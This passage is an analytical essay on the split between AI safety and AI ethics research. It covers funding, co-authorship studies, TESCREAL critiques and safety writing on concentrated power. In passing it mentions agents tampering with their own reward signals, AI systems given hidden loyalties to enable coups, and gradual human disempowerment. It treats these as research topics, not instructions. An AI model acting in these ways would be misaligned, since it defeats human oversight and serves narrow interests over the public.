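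But the two groups do not divide this neatly. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues is entirely structural, but Bender, Gebru and colleagues, who wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, answered the 2023 pause letter by calling the race a set of decisions. Bristow and colleagues find a similar reversal in the stereotypes of the two camps. In these stereotypes, ethics researchers believe that developers have a great deal of freedom and should answer for how they use it, while safety researchers see developers as partly constrained by geopolitics and competition.

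A better way to distinguish the groups is by what they treat as fixed. Safety researchers usually take the owners of AI companies as given and try to change the rules under which the companies compete, while critics want to change who the owners are or what the law lets them own. They therefore propose different policies. For example, a researcher who never asks why Microsoft could demand a fifth of OpenAI's revenue is unlikely to propose separating cloud companies from AI developers.

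However, the choice of what to treat as fixed may itself follow from expectations about how fast AI will progress. Breaking up a large company can take a decade of litigation. Someone who expects dangerous systems within three years may accept the present owners only because there is no time to replace them, and could support the critics' reforms if AI progressed more slowly.

### People alive today and people not yet born

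DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces a 2024 paper in which Timnit Gebru and Torres attribute the pursuit of AGI to its supporters' ideology. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements. These include transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance people, longtermism, which holds that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics, and effective altruism, which uses evidence to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many AI safety researchers came from effective altruism. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that that movement's attitudes to race, class and disability survive among people building AGI, and that these people use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

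Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on this history. They say that a bridge or a drug can be tested against a defined purpose, but a system meant to do everything has no such purpose and so can't be tested properly. Developers should therefore build systems for specific tasks instead. Many safety researchers would accept the premise, since one of their own main worries is that general systems are hard to test.

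The historical argument is weaker as a criticism of what safety researchers believe. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which is still sound. An idea's origins can be a good reason to check it for prejudice, but they cannot show that it is false. Brennan adds that the acronym groups opponents together as if they were allies. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it costs lives. They share assumptions about how important AI will be, but Brennan points out that many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

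Brennan's main objection is that the dispute is about facts. For large risks, the arithmetic supports this. If AI had a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive, the expected death toll would be 80 million, which would be urgent even to someone who gave future generations no weight. If the chance were one in a million, the expected toll would be 8,000, and many present harms would come first. Someone who also counted a trillion future people would add a million lost lives and might still put extinction first. Longtermism therefore makes the most difference to the priorities of people who think the risk is tiny, and most safety researchers think it is much larger.

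Bristow and colleagues identify another difference in values, unrelated to the future. Safety research mostly reflects a utilitarian concern for the greatest number of people, while AI ethics gives priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. If a regulator could either spare a million office workers a small loss or protect a thousand data workers from lasting trauma, a utilitarian would compare the total losses, whereas someone who gives priority to the worst-off might protect the data workers even if that prevented slightly less harm overall. This difference fits the critics' choice of cases better than indifference to the future does, since Te Hiku, for example, guards its recordings partly for speakers who have not yet been born.

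Critics also object that worrying about extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Roytburg and Miller call this the "Distraction Argument" but did not set out to test it. They counted 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025, which is a little evidence against the argument. But two of the conferences were devoted largely to ethics and published nearly 1,500 papers between them, so safety probably had the larger share at the other ten. Counts of papers also do not measure how ministers and journalists divide their attention.

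### Money and closeness to the companies

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes safety researchers as a community that recruits, trains and funds its own members. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave large sums to organisations, research projects and media that spread the community's ideas. Community members also found jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, where they could influence how others thought about AI.

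A critic could reasonably conclude that the AI safety field treats the companies gently because its members work there or hope to. An OpenAI employee can propose better testing and keep their job, but might lose it for campaigning to break up the company.

This explanation has limits. Armstrong and colleagues published their race model in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so salaries from those companies cannot have produced the analysis. The FTX fund dissolved when Bankman-Fried's business collapsed in November 2022, yet Ahmed and colleagues found the community still thriving. Safety researchers outside the companies have also become some of the companies' fiercest opponents, as the November 2026 statement against Anthropic showed.

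Critics have also received company money. Crawford worked at Microsoft Research, and Phan and colleagues documented how widely the industry funds AI ethics. Funders outside the industry have interests too. Gebru's institute began with support from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, which have long funded work on inequality, just as donors worried about extinction fund research on it. In both cases, the donors may have chosen people who already agreed with them.

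A better test would compare researchers who suddenly lost their grants when the FTX fund collapsed with similar researchers funded by other sources, to see whether the first group changed topics or became more critical of AI companies. The evidence so far suggests that funding did more to determine which ideas grew than to create them.

### Training, conferences and forums

Safety and ethics researchers also drew their methods from different sources. According to Bristow and colleagues, AI ethics grew out of research on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science, while the safety field's older roots lie in the engineering problem of controlling machines. Ahmed and colleagues identify four activities that hold the safety community together: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A student could take part in all four without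 encountering the sociology of labour. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that the field avoided some of academia's faults by building its own intellectual world, but may also have lost some of academia's strengths.

Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, researchers at the think tank Data & Society, argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists constrain what mainstream computer science journals and conferences publish (quoted in Hendrix, 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). If so, scholars who want to write about corporate power have to publish elsewhere, where safety researchers are less likely to read them.

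Roytburg and Miller measured the separation by studying co-authorship. They used keywords, then a language model, to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 conference papers. A paper with only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and one with both as mixed. They classified authors the same way and kept the 4,564 who had written at least two papers. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations took place within one camp.

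That figure hides a large middle group. Of the 4,564 authors, 51 per cent were classed as mixed, since a single paper with keywords from both lists was enough to qualify. The study reports that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' were with their own side. These percentages imply that for every 100 collaborations between two safety researchers, there were about 77 between two ethics researchers and 36 between the two sides. Collaborations within a side therefore make up 177 out of 213, or 83.1 per cent, which matches the headline figure. This match is possible only if every author in the calculation belongs to one side or the other, so the calculation must have either left out the mixed authors or assigned them to a side. Random pairing between two groups of this size would produce about 51 per cent, so the separation is real.

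The study's other results are less dramatic. 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs are connected within five steps, each linking two co-authors, compared with 21.5 per cent when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled at random. Roytburg and Miller also stress that 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the camps run through the best-connected 1 per cent of authors. The figure is still 52.9 per cent with shuffled labels, so most of this dependence on a few people comes from the structure of the whole network rather than the split between safety and ethics.

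Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared what AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about. They collected 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many of them from the websites of 35 laboratories and research groups because safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. One author read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three risks and remedies. Both fields worked on explaining how models reach their answers, on unreliable benchmarks and on weak governance. Ethics research often involved the people a system affects, which safety research almost never did. Ethics papers also covered labour and the environment much more, while safety papers dealt with problems such as agents that tamper with their own reward signals.

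Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used software to turn each abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close the two collections were each year. Safety papers moved towards the average ethics paper, while ethics papers did not move towards safety in the same way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike. Another possibility is that safety researchers turned from simulated agents to chatbots used by the public, and so began writing about users, bias and harm without adopting the politics of ethics researchers.

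Neither study can show why the fields separated. A map of co-authors looks the same whether people disagree because they never work together or avoid working together because they disagree. Roytburg and Miller mention separate funding streams but did not measure them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study funding, lobbying or ideology, and acknowledge that private funding, lobbying and geopolitics "may be the primary drivers" of the most hostile disputes. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to follow individuals over time and see whether a new job, grant or co-author came before a change of topic.

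Both studies also measure something broader than political-economy critique. Much of the ethics research they include concerns fairness and discrimination, so a fairness researcher who writes with a safety researcher counts as a bridge even if neither has written about who owns an AI company. Many of the critics in this dispute also publish books, policy reports and articles in journals that neither study covered.

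The definition of the field also matters. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition of AI safety as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm caused by AI systems. They argue that the field often defines itself more narrowly, for instance in terms of catastrophe, and that the broad definition would be better. The broad definition would include research on bias and privacy, but it would still exclude the low pay of Kenyan labellers, because a company's purchasing decisions caused that harm, not an AI system.

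### Safety research on concentrated power

Since 2025 safety researchers have written much more about power. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of a safety textbook, Grey and Segerie (2025) list concentrated power and mass unemployment among the risks that can arise without any AI system misbehaving. They also say that corporate indifference, meaning companies accepting known risks for profit, makes every other risk worse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, covers the centralisation of power among other risks. One comment describes a future in which people hand most of their decisions to tools owned by the two largest AI companies.

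In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the most influential of these arguments, Jan Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they could not function without them. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and artists need audiences. This dependence gives people influence beyond their votes, because they can strike, emigrate or refuse to fire on a crowd.

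Suppose AI becomes cheaper and better than people in these roles. A company that replaces its staff can then undercut one that does not, and a government that automates its army or tax office may outperform its rivals. Each replacement makes sense to whoever orders it, but institutions that need people less also have less reason to respond to them.

These changes also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to get laws passed that favour automation. Automated officials can enforce those laws without public cooperation, and AI-made news and entertainment can make the result seem normal. People may eventually be unable to regain their influence, or even protect their survival, without any AI rebelling or anyone planning the outcome.

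Zuboff had already made part of this argument when she contrasted Google with Ford. Kulveit and colleagues extend it from companies to governments and culture. They also accept the critics' view that ordinary incentives can do great harm without a malicious machine, and they call for comprehensive regulation and large social changes.

*Gradual Disempowerment* still differs from the critics' work on who loses. It is concerned with the influence of humanity as a whole, and in its worst case even the owners of AI companies lose control. Critics would object that humanity has never shared this influence. The labellers in Nairobi could not bargain with OpenAI in 2021, and Māori children could not refuse English-only schools. On this view, automation spreads an old kind of powerlessness to people who have not experienced it before, while making a few others extremely rich. The disagreement affects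 policy because limiting AI's role in government would help if machines threaten everyone, but would do little about a small group of owners who use the machines as intended.

The argument also depends on AI continuing to spread. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Strikes, elections and financial crashes have interrupted the spread of new technologies before, and political economists study such events closely. Workers who expect to lose their bargaining power also have a reason to use it while they still have it.

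Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar come closer to the critics in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), because they name people as the threat. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. A head of state or company executive with loyal AI systems would need far fewer. The researchers worry about systems that obey one leader, systems with hidden loyalties that their makers have built in, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful models. They propose independent audits and rules that stop any one person from directing such systems. These measures would guard against an illegal seizure of power, but most critics are more concerned with power that companies acquire legally, through contracts, investment and market share.

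*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, borrows from research on oil-rich countries. Rulers who live on oil revenue can neglect schools and ignore what citizens want because they do not need citizens' taxes. AI could have the same effect everywhere. If a government raises 80 per cent of its revenue by taxing wages, a general strike threatens most of its budget. If that share falls to 10 per cent because AI companies pay the rest, the same strike does an eighth of the damage. This is political economy in the full sense because it explains rulers' behaviour by the source of their revenue. Drago and Laine still give technology a large part in the solution, including AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them.

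In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, the economists O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) take the danger of AGI seriously but blame an economy organised around endless growth. They quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who says of mass unemployment, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system". They would treat AI as common property, cap its use of resources and favour tools over independent agents. They would also replace maximising with *satisficing*, which means stopping once a result is good enough.

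O'Neill and colleagues show that a critic of capitalism need not dismiss AGI, but they conclude too quickly that AGI developed in a growth economy would learn to pursue exponential growth. A company's wish to grow affects which models it builds and how fast, but it does not automatically become the model's own goal. A company could train a model to be modest and helpful and still use it to expand. Even countries that had given up economic growth might race to build AI for their armies.

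The two groups' remedies overlap in places. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, want writers, scientists and communities to negotiate jointly over the use of their information. They urge safety advocates to support this because it would limit the power of a few AI companies and help developers see more closely what goes into their models. Joint negotiation would also let many other groups do what Te Hiku did for one language. But writers who jointly set terms for AI companies could face the same antitrust problem as AI companies that jointly slow down, so Vincent and colleagues ask competition authorities to clarify or relax the rules.
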